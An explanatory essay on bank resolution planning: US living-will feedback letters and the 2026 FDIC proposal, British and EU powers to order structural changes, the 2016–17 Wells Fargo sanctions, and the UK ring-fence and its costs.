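On 22 May 2026 the agencies announced that they had found no shortcoming or deficiency in the 2025 plans of the eight largest US banks or of 56 foreign ones. The four banks with derivatives weaknesses had addressed them, according to the Federal Reserve's *Agencies publish resolution plan feedback letters for certain domestic and foreign banking* (2026). Bank of America, for example, had improved its wind-down model so it could estimate its needs from positions on dates outside its normal reporting cycle, Banking Dive reports.

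According to the agencies' letter to Citigroup (Federal Reserve, 2026), the bank had built a new forecasting system, centralized its data and learned to model several scenarios. The agencies also gave it a new exercise in which its most important subsidiaries needed more money than the group had ready for them. Citigroup identified the shortfall and proposed to cover it by selling assets faster, delaying less important payments and borrowing from the discount window, the Federal Reserve's standing lending facility for banks. The agencies accepted this answer, so they apparently do not count such loans as extraordinary support.

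Citigroup's record is worse than the announcement suggests, because a shortcoming that the agencies found in its 2021 plan, concerning the reliability of its data, is still open. They don't expect to close it until the bank has solved the problems behind an enforcement order that the Federal Reserve issued in October 2020. In 2024 they linked the derivatives failure to the same data problems. Citigroup has filed two more plans since 2021 without fixing the shortcoming, and the agencies have not jointly called it a deficiency, although their regulation allows them to.

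Most of the evidence that Citigroup has repaired its derivatives forecasts also comes from Citigroup itself. The agencies relied on the 2025 plan and on reports by the bank's risk managers and internal auditors, and their letter mentions no repeat of the fast and slow runs. Moore & Van Allen see a growing willingness to trust banks' internal checks, and connect it with a wider move towards deregulation and with staff shortages at the agencies. Relying on these checks calls for some caution, because the Bank of England's exercises sometimes revealed more serious problems than a bank's own auditors had found. The agencies expect to run more tests when they review the 2027 plans.

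Jonathan Gould, who supervises national banks as comptroller of the currency, is skeptical of those tests. He sits on the FDIC's board and abstained from its vote on the May letters. Gould (2026) disputes the legal basis of demands that first appeared in such letters. He also doubts that more testing would add much, because the failure of one of the largest banks will "almost certainly not" go according to plan. He is probably right about how a failure would go, but that is a better argument against long plans than against tests, because the fast run and the shortfall exercise both measured whether Citigroup could cope when the assumptions in its plan turned out to be wrong.

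In September 2026 the agencies published their findings on another 15 banks, five US and ten foreign, which had filed their plans by October 2025 (Federal Reserve, 2025). The agencies doubted whether American Express's plan was feasible but found no deficiency in any of the 15, as Sanneh (2026) reported in *Fed & FDIC cite 'significant uncertainty' in Amex living will*.

### The FDIC's separate rule for insured banks

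A section 165(d) plan deals mainly with the bankruptcy of the holding company. The FDIC would take over the insured bank inside the group and usually hope to sell it quickly, so it also needs to know how that bank works. For this reason, the FDIC has required insured banks with at least $50 billion of assets to file plans directly with it since 2012.

The FDIC strengthened this rule in 2024 with *Resolution Plans Required for Insured Depository Institutions With $100 Billion or More*. Banks with at least $100 billion in assets must file full plans, and those with $50 billion to $100 billion file shorter sets of information. In a full plan, a bank must describe how it might fail, choose a strategy for the FDIC to follow and identify parts of the business that the FDIC could sell separately. The FDIC then decides whether the plan is credible.

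On 25 June 2026 the FDIC proposed removing much of this. The table follows Cleary Gottlieb's *FDIC Proposes Overhaul of Resolution Planning Rule for Insured Depository Institutions* (2026).

| | Rule of 2024 | Proposal of June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest bank covered | $50 billion of assets | $100 billion, adjusted for inflation |
| Number of banks | 48 | 32 |
| Timing | Every two years for banks in the eight largest US groups, every three for others, with updates in between | Every three years, with notice of material changes |
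| Strategy for the bank's failure | Required in full plans | Not required |
| Estimate of the bank's value in a failure | Required in full plans | Not required |
| What the FDIC decides | Whether the plan is credible | Whether the submission meets the content requirements |
| Tests of what the bank can do | Expected | Not expected |
| Public section | Required | None |

The FDIC would ask banks for more information. They would have to map their computer systems, describe the derivatives and similar contracts that they and their subsidiaries hold, and identify key staff who also work for another company in the group. They would also have to state when they stop processing deposits and loans each day, because the FDIC needs to know when it can halt or redirect payments after taking over. Some of these requests come from problems the FDIC had in the bank failures of 2023.

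Travis Hill, the FDIC's chairman, wants quick access to this kind of operational data instead of the long narratives that banks now write, according to Sanneh's *FDIC's Hill proposes fundamental resolution-planning reform* (2026). Hill argued in 2023 that the FDIC and the possible buyers would decide how to sell a failed regional bank, whatever the bank had written beforehand. The FDIC also believes that much of the required analysis duplicates work it would have to do anyway. Gould voted for the proposal on similar grounds. In the OCC's *Comptroller Issues Statement at FDIC Board Meeting* (2026), he objects to the FDIC "outsourcing" its responsibilities to banks and says he would rather it rebuilt its own ability to carry out a resolution. The FDIC expects the paperwork for each submission to fall by about half.

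The FDIC has proposed a financial incentive to replace some of the pressure on banks. A bank's deposit insurance premium would depend partly on whether it could fill an online data room for potential buyers within a set time and give the FDIC access to its systems or suppliers. Gould describes the premium reduction as optional, so a bank might decide that the discount is not worth the cost of preparing.

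A reasonable argument for keeping the existing 2024 rule is that the FDIC adopted it partly because it had lacked planning information about the banks that failed in 2023. Hill thinks the rule went far beyond the lessons of those failures. A lack of information is a good reason to collect data, which the FDIC would continue to do, but a weaker reason to make banks write hypothetical strategies.

The better argument for requiring a strategy is that a bank may discover obstacles while writing it. For example, a bank that depends on its parent for computers and staff now has to identify how that dependence could obstruct a sale and what it could do about it. Under the proposal, it would only have to describe the dependence. The FDIC would have to work out the consequences itself, and could no longer press the bank for changes by finding its submission "not credible". A bank could submit complete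 and accurate information showing that it would be extremely hard to sell, and still satisfy the rule. Banks had complained in 2024 that credibility was a subjective standard that the FDIC might apply inconsistently.

Cleary Gottlieb points out that the proposal would bring the United States closer to the EU, where the authorities write the plans. But the two are moving apart on testing. The Single Resolution Board is relying more on tests, while the FDIC would stop making credibility findings and stop expecting tests under this rule. The proposal therefore depends heavily on the FDIC doing the analysis that banks would stop doing.

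The public comment period ended on 31 August 2026, and no final rule appears to have followed by the start of October. The 2024 rule is still law, but the FDIC has stopped applying much of it. ABA Banking Journal reports that in April 2025 the FDIC waived content it considered speculative or of low value, including the description of how the bank might fail. The FDIC has since exempted banks from the filings due in October 2026 and in 2027, according to Compliance Alliance.

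Changes to section 165(d) plans are at an earlier stage. In May 2026, Hill said in *Statement by Chairman Travis Hill on Title I Feedback Letters* that he expected to discuss with the Federal Reserve which parts of that process to reconsider. In July, Cleary Gottlieb still described a similar shift from analysis to operational data as a possibility. The eight largest US banks' next full plans are due in 2027.

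## The legal powers to order changes before failure

When an authority assesses a bank and finds a serious obstacle to resolution, the bank may disagree about the danger or think removing the obstacle is too expensive. The authority then needs a legal power to order the change. It also needs good reasons, because it is imposing costs on a healthy company that may never fail.

### The British timeline

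In Britain, section 3A of the Banking Act 2009, which a 2014 order added, gives the Bank of England the power to address impediments to the resolution of institutions and their groups. The Bank could not use the power until it had published a policy on it, which it did in December 2015. It can direct British banks, building societies and some investment firms, as well as their British holding companies and financial subsidiaries. It can't direct a British group's foreign subsidiaries or a foreign bank's British branch, as it explained to banks in 2015.

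Suppose Calder's computer company has no contract obliging it to keep serving the retail bank under a new owner. Officials conclude that this is a substantive impediment, and their conclusion starts the formal procedure. The law sets the four-month and one-month periods in this table, and the other intervals are examples.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 1 March | The Bank of England notifies Calder of the impediment |
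| 1 July | Calder's proposal is due, after four months |
| 1 September | The Bank of England finds the proposal inadequate and gives a direction, with its reasons and a period for objections |
| 1 October | Calder's plan for carrying out the direction is due, after one month |
| 15 October | The Bank of England considers Calder's objections and confirms the direction |
| Later | The direction takes effect once the time for an appeal has run out or the appeal has ended |

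Calder proposes a remedy first, so it can look for the cheapest one that works. It offers to write the contracts over four years, as it replaces its old systems, but officials decide that this is too slow. One respondent to the 2015 consultation asked for a more flexible deadline for proposals than four months. The Bank of England replied that it had no discretion over this, although carrying out the remedy could take longer. A bank that falls short of its required capital or loss-absorbing debt now has only two weeks to make a proposal.

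The Bank of England has wide discretion in deciding whether a weakness is substantive, but much less once it has decided that it is. If Calder's proposal is inadequate or never arrives, the Bank must use its power to order changes. Officials who would rather keep negotiating may therefore prefer to call the weakness a shortcoming and withhold the formal notice.

Calder can appeal to the Upper Tribunal, a senior court, against the finding of an impediment, the rejection of its proposal or the direction itself. The direction normally takes effect only after the appeal is decided, so Calder does not have to make an expensive change that the court might later cancel. However, a bank could use an appeal to delay a change for as long as the case lasts. The Bank of England can prevent this by making a direction take effect immediately, if it reasonably considers that necessary. It can also give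 a direction outside the regular assessment, for example when a bank is close to failure and an obstacle must be removed quickly. The bank then has no right to the four months, but it can still object and appeal.

### What the Bank of England can order

The current policy, which the Bank of England published in December 2024, lists twelve kinds of direction. They fall roughly into three groups.

| Type of change | What the Bank of England can tell a bank to do |
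|---|---|
| Legal entities | Change its legal or operational structure so that critical functions can be separated from the rest; set up a financial holding company |
| Funding | Amend an agreement for financial support within the group, or consider making one; limit how much it could lose to one borrower or in total; hold a minimum amount of capital and loss-absorbing debt; issue or keep particular kinds of that debt; try to renegotiate debt so that a write-down would work under foreign law |
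| Operations | Sign agreements for services that critical functions need; produce information; sell specified assets; stop or limit particular activities; stop or limit the development of new or existing businesses |

The groups overlap, because selling a business changes a bank's funding as well as its operations. The Bank of England may also order measures that are not on the list. If many banks have the same problem, it can direct all of them at once or ask the Prudential Regulation Authority to make a general rule.

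Before it gives a direction, the Bank of England has to show that the measure would deal with the impediment and that the burden is proportionate. It must consider how much the impediment threatens financial stability, and how the remedy would affect the bank's business, the bank's own stability, its ability to contribute to the economy, the UK's financial markets and the stability of the financial system. At Calder, officials could order the group to put the missing contracts in place within a year or to sell the computer company. If the contracts would solve the problem, a forced sale would be hard to defend before the tribunal.

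A direction doesn't override other people's rights. If the Bank of England directed Calder to close a business, Calder would still have to honour its existing contracts with customers and suppliers, which could slow the closure.

If a bank disobeys, the Bank of England can publish a statement about it, impose a fine of whatever size it considers appropriate, order the bank to stop the conduct, and ban individuals from managing banks.

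One respondent in 2015 pointed out that directors have a legal duty to promote their company's success. The Bank of England answered that directions would be in a bank's long-term interest, since investors who no longer expected a government rescue would price its risks properly. That argument is good for the financial system as a whole but less convincing for the bank's shareholders, who benefit from cheap borrowing if lenders expect a rescue.

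### The EU procedure and the American ladder

The British procedure closely resembles the EU's because Britain wrote it to implement an EU law, the Bank Recovery and Resolution Directive. Article 17 of the directive sets the same four-month period and lists similar measures. If a bank has subsidiaries in several EU countries, those countries' authorities meet in a "resolution college" and try to agree on the measures. The 2015 British rules allowed another four months for this.

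Under Article 10 of the Single Resolution Mechanism Regulation, the Single Resolution Board decides which measures to require of the euro area's largest banks and instructs national authorities to impose them. A bank can appeal to the Board's appeal panel, but the measures still apply during the appeal unless the panel suspends them. The EU's procedure is stricter than the British one in this respect.

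In the United States, the Federal Reserve and the FDIC can impose stricter requirements or restrictions on a bank that doesn't fix a deficiency in its resolution plan. If the deficiency remains after two years, they can force the bank to sell assets or operations. Under the regulation *Failure to cure deficiencies on resubmission of a resolution plan* (eCFR), the requirements or restrictions end on the day both agencies agree that a revised plan has solved the problem. Before ordering a sale, the agencies must consult the council of US regulators that monitors risks to the financial system. Both agencies must agree at every step, so either can stop the process.

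The Bank of England can use its first direction to order a bank to fix the problem, including through a sale, whereas the American agencies begin with measures that mainly put pressure on the bank. A ban on acquisitions, for example, may stop a bank from becoming harder to break up, but it doesn't make it easier.

### The sanctions on Wells Fargo

Wells Fargo was the only large bank that failed to fix its plan after the rejections of April 2016. Under the plan, the FDIC would take over the main bank, move it into a bridge bank and then split it into regional units for sale. Most of the other large banks planned for only the parent company to enter bankruptcy. According to *The Long Journey to “Adequate”* (2017), a law review article about the case, Wells Fargo had seemed better placed than the other banks whose plans were rejected.

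In their letter to Wells Fargo, the Federal Reserve and FDIC (2016) identified three deficiencies. The first concerned governance. The bank had made material errors in its financial projections and had to resubmit them. Its original figures for liquid assets, such as cash, were inconsistent with the assumption that the bank had failed.

The second deficiency concerned shared services. Wells Fargo had not identified all the services each regional unit would need, so nobody could be sure a buyer could run that unit. The agencies did not consider it enough that the services were all within the main bank and its subsidiaries.

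The third was about "legal entity rationalization", which means arranging a group's companies so that they match its businesses and are easier to separate. The agencies had told Wells Fargo in 2014 to write criteria for this. They found the bank's criteria too vague to lead to action, and worried that its accompanying commercial principles might take priority over them.

In the public part of its October 2016 submission, Wells Fargo said it believed it had remedied the deficiencies. The agencies agreed only that it had remedied those in governance. According to the law review article, the bank had written that applying its new criteria to its existing structure would need "additional research and further assessments".

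On 13 December 2016 the Federal Reserve and the FDIC barred Wells Fargo from setting up international banking entities and from acquiring any non-bank subsidiary. Their announcement, *Agencies announce determinations on October resolution plan submissions* (2016), gave the bank until 31 March 2017 to send another revision. If that revision failed, the agencies would cap the bank's non-bank and broker-dealer assets at their 30 September 2016 level. If the problems remained after two years, the agencies could require the bank to sell assets or operations. The boards of both agencies approved the decisions unanimously.

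Wells Fargo sent its revision in March, and the agencies lifted the restrictions on 24 April 2017, a little over four months after imposing them (Federal Reserve and FDIC's *Agencies announce Wells Fargo has remediated resolution plan deficiencies* (2017)). HousingWire's *Wells Fargo clears living will hurdle; sanctions removed by Fed, FDIC* quotes the letter explaining the decision. The bank had given examples of organisational changes that resulted from its criteria, and had set up procedures to keep applying them. It had also mapped its critical services and found cases where the way it provided them might not fit the criteria. The agencies accepted its statement that it was dealing with these cases.

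The sanctions came with a specific threat and a short deadline, which Wells Fargo met. But the agencies had not ordered it to separate any particular company or service, and some of the work was unfinished when they lifted the restrictions. The four other banks with rejected plans had fixed their deficiencies without sanctions, so Wells Fargo might also have done so with a little more time. The case is evidence that fairly mild restrictions can get a bank to finish its planning. Because the agencies never had to try to force a bank to break itself up, it is much weaker evidence that they could.

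### How often authorities have used these powers

Any count of how often authorities have ordered changes to banks has to leave out routine requirements for loss-absorbing capital and debt. The Bank of England can set these requirements under section 3A, but they are a normal part of planning for a large bank's failure. The 2014 text of section 3A put them in a separate subsection from orders to change a bank's structure or activities. Counting them could make an authority seem to be restructuring banks constantly when it was only setting their funding requirements.

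The Bank of England doesn't appear to publish a count of its restructuring orders. It decides case by case whether to make one public, and several respondents in 2015 wanted it to do so only in very limited circumstances. The Bank found no substantive impediment at the eight largest banks in 2022 or 2024, so those assessments can't have led to an order through the normal procedure. It is harder to know whether smaller banks have received orders, or whether any bank has received one outside the assessments.

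The public evidence from the euro area is also indirect. No bank seems to have received the worst grade in the Single Resolution Board's provisional results for the end of 2025, so the results do not suggest that an order is coming. In the United States, where the agencies announce such decisions, Wells Fargo appears to be the only bank they have restricted under section 165(d). The agencies seem never to have reached the stage of ordering a sale.

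### Changes without an order

One possible reason formal orders are few is that banks usually change before an authority needs to give one. A bank that acts early can choose its own remedy and avoid a public dispute, and the authority doesn't have to prove that an order is proportionate or defend it in court. Between 2022 and 2024, for example, the Bank of England lifted six of the seven shortcomings it had identified at banks without announcing any order.

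American banks also reorganised themselves. The agencies acknowledged in their letter that by April 2016 Wells Fargo had increased its liquid assets, signed an industry agreement to stop derivatives contracts from ending abruptly, and closed many legal entities. It is difficult to know how much of this came from the threat of sanctions. The agencies counted closures from December 2008, when Wells Fargo bought Wachovia, another large bank. The merged bank would have closed some duplicate entities anyway.

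Authorities may also be reluctant to use their powers even when a bank doesn't change. Citigroup's data shortcoming from 2021 was still open in 2026, and the agencies had not jointly called it a deficiency. The threat of a sanction is likely to weaken if banks see that a problem can stay open for years without one.

Informal pressure can also push banks towards the wrong changes. In a memo on the 2016 findings, the law firm Cleary Gottlieb warned that the agencies were steering banks towards a single pattern for their debt, equity, legal entities and operations. The firm thought this might help with a single-point-of-entry resolution but could leave banks less flexible, and even less resilient, in an unforeseen crisis. A proportionality test like the British one lets a bank formally raise such an objection, whereas no court examines whether a voluntary change was worth making.

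### The dispute over guidance and feedback letters

Jonathan Gould, the comptroller of the currency, thinks the US agencies have used informal pressure to create duties they had no right to create. *Remarks of Jonathan V. Gould* (Gould, 2026) sets out the argument most fully. Gould used to draft resolution plans, and banks hired him to check the models behind them.

Gould accepts that Congress clearly required section 165(d) plans but objects to how the agencies decide what the plans must contain. Under US administrative law, an agency generally has to propose a rule and invite public comments before imposing a binding requirement. Guidance doesn't need this process because it isn't supposed to be binding. In April 2016 the agencies rejected five banks' plans and, at the same time, issued guidance for the eight largest banks' 2017 plans. They told the banks to "satisfactorily address" it.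 Gould argues that this made the guidance compulsory in practice, because a bank that ignored it risked another rejection and eventually a forced sale.

The requirements also affected how the banks operated. Gould says the guidance on legal entities led banks to reorganise. The agencies expected banks to estimate how much capital and cash they would need in a resolution, and to have enough available. Banks have built these estimates into their internal rules, so a figure that first appeared in guidance could help determine when a bank files for bankruptcy. Gould considers the models behind the estimates speculative and less rigorous than other financial models.

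The agencies' April 2016 letter described their earlier guidance more modestly, saying that what they gave Wells Fargo between 2013 and 2015 was meant to help it write a plan that met the law's requirements. If the 2016 guidance had the same purpose, the Dodd-Frank Act's test was still the binding standard, and the guidance only explained how the agencies expected to apply it. A bank could then, in principle, meet the standard another way.

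The agencies' December 2016 announcement makes this hard to accept. It told the eight banks that the agencies might find their 2017 plans not credible if the plans did not satisfactorily address the guidance. "Might" left some room for a different approach, but few boards would have risked a public rejection by taking one. Gould's description of what happened with the 2016 guidance is persuasive.

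Gould is less persuasive about the rejections. He says that the agencies rejected the 2015 plans because of expectations they had never stated publicly. Wells Fargo, however, had received a letter in November 2014 that asked for legal-entity criteria and agreements on shared services. The letter also warned that the bank's next plan could fail without demonstrable progress. The letter was confidential at the time, so Gould may be right that the public didn't know about these expectations, but Wells Fargo had been told about them.

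In 2018 the agencies put largely the same guidance out for public comment, and they finalised it in 2019. This answers part of Gould's complaint, since banks and outsiders could now object on the record. But by then the banks had already reorganised around the 2016 version. The consultation also didn't make the guidance a legally binding rule, though Gould believes banks still have to follow it in practice.

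Gould also complains that the term "shortcomings" is "not found in law". The Dodd-Frank Act does not use the term, but the agencies' joint regulation defines it (eCFR, *Review of resolution plans; resubmission of deficient resolution plans*). *Resolution Plans Required* (2019), a formal rule issued by the Federal Reserve and FDIC, replaced their older regulation with this one. The term therefore has a legal basis, even if particular demands that the agencies attach to it do not.

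Gould has a better case against demands that the agencies first made in letters after the consultation. In 2024 the agencies told the eight largest banks to develop an "assurance framework", a system with at least five elements for checking that their preparations would work. The 2026 letters then discussed whether the banks had complied. Gould called those letters relatively benign but the process behind them "extralegal". Citigroup's failed test shows why it is sensible to check preparations, but that doesn't explain why the agencies couldn't have proposed the requirement as a rule and let banks comment first.

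The agencies could meet the legal objection by putting the important requirements into a regulation. A regulation would take longer to issue than a letter and would be harder to change when a test revealed something new. Gould would accept a regulation for some of the requirements, but he would prefer to abolish the capital and cash estimates. He also suggests that banks could submit plans only once every five to ten years. A regulation would not settle these last two points, which concern whether the plans are worth their cost.

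British banks have clearer rights once the formal procedure begins, but section 3A lets them appeal only if the Bank of England finds a substantive impediment. A large British bank can therefore face public pressure to reorganise because of a published grade of "shortcoming", which it cannot appeal under that section.

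## Changes to legal entities

Many of the changes authorities seek at banks concern legal entities, the separate companies that make up a group. Managers usually run a large bank by business line, such as mortgages or currency trading, but insolvency and resolution work company by company, because a company holds the licence, employs the staff, signs the contracts and owes the debts. If a business line has its contracts in one company and its staff in another, an authority can't sell it by selling a company. It has to separate the business from both companies, which can't be done in a weekend.

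### A trading business in three companies

Calder, the imaginary British bank, sells interest-rate swaps to firms with variable-rate loans. The customer pays Calder a fixed rate and receives a variable one. The retail bank signs these contracts because the customers have their accounts there. Calder loses money on them if interest rates rise, so its New York trading company holds hedges, which are opposite contracts with other banks. A subsidiary in Dublin employs the traders and looks after the cash that customers and other banks have pledged.

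Calder then reorganises. It moves the whole business into a new company, Calder Swaps, which the holding company owns directly.

| What a buyer needs | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Customers' contracts | In the retail bank, among its other business | In Calder Swaps |
| Hedges | In New York, among other trades | In Calder Swaps |
| Traders | In Dublin, with staff from other businesses | In Calder Swaps |
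| Pledged cash | In Dublin | In Calder Swaps |
| Computers | From the group's computer company | From the group's computer company, under a contract that survives a sale |
| What the buyer could take quickly | Probably only the customers' contracts | The whole business |

Before the reorganisation, the Bank of England could order the customers' contracts to move to a buyer, but it might need American help to move the hedges. Suppose a one-percentage-point rise in interest rates causes a £200 million loss on the customers' contracts and a £200 million gain on the hedges. A buyer that took only the customers' contracts would have nothing to offset the loss. It would have to find new hedges on Monday morning, just after a large bank had failed, and few buyers would accept that.

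After the reorganisation, the buyer can buy the shares in Calder Swaps. The contracts stay with the same company, so the customers don't have to sign anything. The buyer still needs regulators' approval and time to examine the books. If the swaps caused Calder's failure, there may be no buyer at any price.

This flexibility has drawbacks even if Calder never fails. Calder Swaps needs its own directors, licence and capital, and can no longer use the retail bank's deposits as cheap funding. Customers who used to deal with one company now deal with two.

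### A holding company with few other debts

A bank that issues its own loss-absorbing bonds may be hard to bail in, because the bonds may rank equally with other debts that the authority wants to spare. Issuing the bonds from a holding company above the bank avoids this through what lawyers call structural subordination. The bondholders have a claim only on the holding company, whose main asset is its shares in the bank. Depositors and suppliers have claims on the bank itself, which has to pay them before its shareholder gets anything.

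Imposing a bank's losses on its holding company's bondholders works properly only if the holding company owes little besides the bonds. Suppose a holding company owes £6 billion to bondholders and £3 billion to trading partners of the same rank, and has assets of only £6 billion. In an insolvency, both groups would lose a third of their money, which is £2 billion for the bondholders. If the authority spares the trading partners to keep markets calm, the bondholders lose £3 billion. They can then claim the extra £1 billion under the "no creditor worse off" safeguard.

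A holding company without such debts is called a clean holding company. Lehman's parent was far from clean because it had guaranteed its subsidiaries' contracts. In 2016 the Federal Reserve adopted a general rule requiring clean holding companies, and it took effect for the largest US banks in 2019. Their parent companies may not borrow short-term from outsiders, sign derivatives contracts with them, or give guarantees that would let a subsidiary's trading partners cancel when the parent fails. The rule also caps most of the parent's other outside debts at 5 percent of its loss-absorbing capacity.

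British banks face a similar expectation if they have to hold loss-absorbing debt beyond their minimum capital. The Independent Panel on Ring-fencing and Proprietary Trading (2022), which Keith Skeoch chaired for the Treasury, thought this was the only real structural demand in the British resolution regime. The Bank of England can also order an individual bank to set up a holding company. The main cost is that the parent replaces cheap short-term borrowing with long-term bonds, whose buyers want extra interest because they are repaid after the bank's own creditors.

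### One American company for each foreign bank

A foreign bank may own several US subsidiaries through different parts of its group, so US officials could have to deal with several separate companies if it fails. To address this, the Federal Reserve adopted a general rule in 2014 requiring foreign banks with at least $50 billion of US assets, excluding branches, to put nearly all their US subsidiaries under one American company by July 2016. This company, called an intermediate holding company, must meet US capital requirements of its own.

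American officials now have one company to supervise and, if necessary, to put through bankruptcy, but the foreign parent has to leave capital in the United States that it might need more urgently elsewhere. The rule also leaves out branches, which are legally part of the foreign bank, so some of the US business remains outside the new company.

### The British ring-fence

Britain has gone further than comparable countries in requiring banks to separate their activities by law. In 2011 the Independent Commission on Banking, led by the economist John Vickers, recommended a "ring-fence" around retail banking. Parliament legislated for it in 2013, and it took full effect on 1 January 2019. A large bank must keep the deposits of individuals and small businesses in a separate company with its own board, capital and cash. With some exceptions, this ring-fenced bank may not trade securities or commodities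 on its own account or lend to other financial institutions. It may deal with the rest of its group only on the terms it would offer an outsider.

The UK's ring-fencing duties apply to banks above a certain size, whether or not an official has found anything wrong with them. The threshold was £25 billion of retail and small-business deposits until February 2025, when the government raised it to £35 billion. The government also exempted banks that do little trading, unless they belong to a group of global importance. Five groups now have ring-fenced banks: Barclays, HSBC, Lloyds, NatWest and Santander.

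The banks divided their business differently, because some of it, such as lending to large companies, could go on either side of the ring-fence. According to the Independent Panel on Ring-fencing and Proprietary Trading, Lloyds and NatWest put most of their assets inside the fence, and Barclays put most of its assets outside. Santander UK moved most of its corporate and investment banking to a British branch of its Spanish parent. That made the British company simpler, but the Bank of England's power to order structural changes doesn't cover branches of foreign banks.

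More changes are coming. HM Treasury's *Safeguarding Stability, Enabling Growth* (2026), a review published in May, keeps the ring-fence but loosens it.

| | Current rule | Planned change |
|---|---|---|
| Size threshold | £35 billion of deposits | A review every three years, starting in 2028 |
| Business that the ring-fenced bank may not normally do | Narrow exceptions, such as small stakes in small British firms | An allowance worth up to 10 percent of its credit exposures, weighted by risk |
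| Regular services from the rest of the group | Only from inside the fence or from a dedicated service company | No special rule; the ordinary rules on continuity would apply |
| Lending to the rest of the group | On an outsider's terms, with capital held against the risk | None |

The Treasury thinks the allowance could lead to up to £80 billion of new finance for British businesses and infrastructure. It consulted on the details until 8 September 2026 and intends to put the final legislation before Parliament in 2027. The Prudential Regulation Authority consulted on the rule on services in *CP10/26* (2026) until 14 October, and a final decision is also due in 2027.

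### What the ring-fence has cost

In 2014 the government expected the restructuring to cost each bank between £100 million and £600 million, and the industry between £0.5 billion and £3 billion, according to the Regulatory Policy Committee's *Banking reform ring fencing secondary legislation* (2014). The panel found the later estimates inconclusive but broadly in line with the government's.

The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Appendices to CP10/26* (2026) updates the panel's estimate of running costs to about £570 million a year for all the banks together, and identifies the separation of companies as the largest part. The total is roughly 2.3 percent of the £24.7 billion that the ring-fenced banks spent on administration in 2025. The estimate relies on figures from the banks, which have an interest in making the costs look high.

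It leaves out costs to customers. In one case the panel describes, a small financial firm kept its capital of about £360,000 in a savings account at a large bank. In 2021 the bank noticed that the ring-fencing rules classed the firm as a financial institution. The rules banned the ring-fenced bank from lending to such firms but allowed it to hold their deposits. The bank had decided not to serve them at all, so it gave the firm 60 days to leave. The firm tried every group with a ring-fenced bank and about 20 other banks, and received two offers, both with conditions it didn't want.

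The ring-fence also changed how banks fund themselves. A 2020 working paper by Bank of England staff, which the panel cites, estimated that retail deposits' share of funding rose by 18 percentage points in the ring-fenced banks and fell by 45 points in the rest of the groups. The ring-fenced banks had more deposits to lend at home, so they competed harder for mortgages. The paper estimates that ring-fencing reduced mortgage margins by 0.17 percentage points, about a tenth of their total fall between 2013 and 2019. The other parts of the groups joined fewer large shared loans, mainly to foreign borrowers. The panel, however, thought the effect on mortgages was minor at most, since margins had started falling years before the banks reorganised.

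### Whether the ring-fence makes banks easier to resolve

The panel accepted that ring-fencing had made large retail banks simpler to supervise and more resilient, but it saw much less benefit for resolvability. If the trading side of a group causes a failure, a separate retail bank may keep its reputation, and a buyer can take it without the bad assets. But the panel thought this would help in only a narrow range of failures, because banks usually lose money on ordinary loans as well.

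Royal Bank of Scotland, which the government rescued in 2008, lost £17.7 billion on credit trading and £32.5 billion on loans between 2007 and 2010. A ring-fence would have put many of those loans inside the protected company. Northern Rock, HBOS, Bradford & Bingley and Dunfermline also failed in the crisis, and none of them had an investment bank to separate.

The other weakness is that companies on both sides of the fence now provide critical functions. When the commission designed the ring-fence, it had in mind deposits, payments and overdrafts. Authorities have since come to regard some derivatives, trade finance and the safekeeping of securities as critical too, and these are often outside the fence. The Bank of England told the panel that it probably couldn't let a company providing them go into insolvency, so saving the retail bank alone would not be enough. The law is still based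 on the assumption that a failed company outside the fence would go into insolvency, and the government plans to change this.

The panel also looked at whether the ring-fence had reduced the hidden subsidy that large banks receive when lenders expect a government rescue. The Bank of England estimated that this subsidy fell from about £45 billion in 2010 to under £5 billion in 2016. The ring-fence took effect only in 2019, although banks were already preparing for it. Both the Bank and the credit rating agencies attributed the fall mainly to the resolution regime.

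These are good reasons to doubt that the ring-fence could replace a resolution regime, but it could still be useful alongside one. If a failure begins in the trading business, an authority would want the deposits to be in a separate company already, even if such failures are less common than those that begin with property loans.

### Legal entity rationalization in the United States

American law limits what a deposit-taking bank may do and how it may deal with the rest of its group. Regulators also expect the eight largest US banks to carry out legal entity rationalization, which gives them more choice than the British ring-fence does. The Federal Reserve's *Guidance on section 165(d) resolution plan submissions by domestic covered companies* treats legal entities and separability as one of six main areas where a resolution could go wrong, along with capital, liquidity, governance, operations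 and derivatives. Each bank has to write criteria for deciding which companies it needs and apply them whenever it creates or changes one.

A useful criterion leads to a decision. Calder could leave its swaps where they were under "Keep the structure as simple as practicable", but would have to move them if the criterion required any business listed for sale in the plan to keep its contracts and hedges in the same company. Wells Fargo's rejected criteria were closer to the first.

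PwC (2017) reviewed the plans that the largest US banks filed that year and reported that some had cut their number of legal entities, "often significantly". Some had also changed how they funded their subsidiaries, or had sold or left certain businesses.

JPMorgan Chase had 3,391 subsidiaries, 451 of them outside the United States, according to a Federal Reserve study cited by Americans for Financial Reform (2013), a campaign group. But the number of companies is a poor measure of how hard a bank would be to resolve. McKinsey's *Resolution planning* gives Lehman 2,985 legal entities in 50 countries, whereas Fleming and Sarkar count 209 subsidiaries in 21. The gap suggests that the counts use different definitions, so a fall from one published figure to another may mean very little.

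Many subsidiaries also do hardly any business. The most important companies are the material entities, which the Office of Financial Research (2016), part of the US Treasury, describes as those significant to a critical operation or a main business line. A bank could close a thousand empty companies and still have its swaps spread across three material entities. Calder's reorganisation added a company, yet it made the swap business easier to sell.

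Legal entity rationalization began with assessments of individual banks, such as Wells Fargo, and later became guidance for all eight banks. The Swiss authority also worked with banks individually. According to the panel, it required Credit Suisse and UBS to show that their essential Swiss services could continue if the bank failed, and both responded by moving their domestic business into separate companies.

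Assessing one bank at a time lets officials ask for a change that fits that bank's business. A general law is harder to bargain over, but it applies to banks that don't need it and encourages others to stay just below the threshold. Germany requires banks with very large trading books to stop certain risky trading or move it into a separate company. By 2022 no bank had set up such a company, because the banks had kept their trading below the threshold or stopped the risky trading. The rule may still have reduced risk.

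### The objection that separation traps capital

Banks complain most about capital that they can't move between subsidiaries. Suppose one subsidiary has £3 billion more capital than it needs and another is £2 billion short. As a single company, the group would have £1 billion to spare. If the law prevents a transfer, the second subsidiary may fail even though the first has enough spare capital to cover the shortfall.

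Separation also makes funding more expensive for the companies without deposits. The Treasury's review cites research showing that, between 2010 and 2019, retail deposits cost ring-fenced banks about 0.7 percentage points less than market borrowing. At that rate, a trading company replacing £10 billion of deposits would pay about £70 million more a year.

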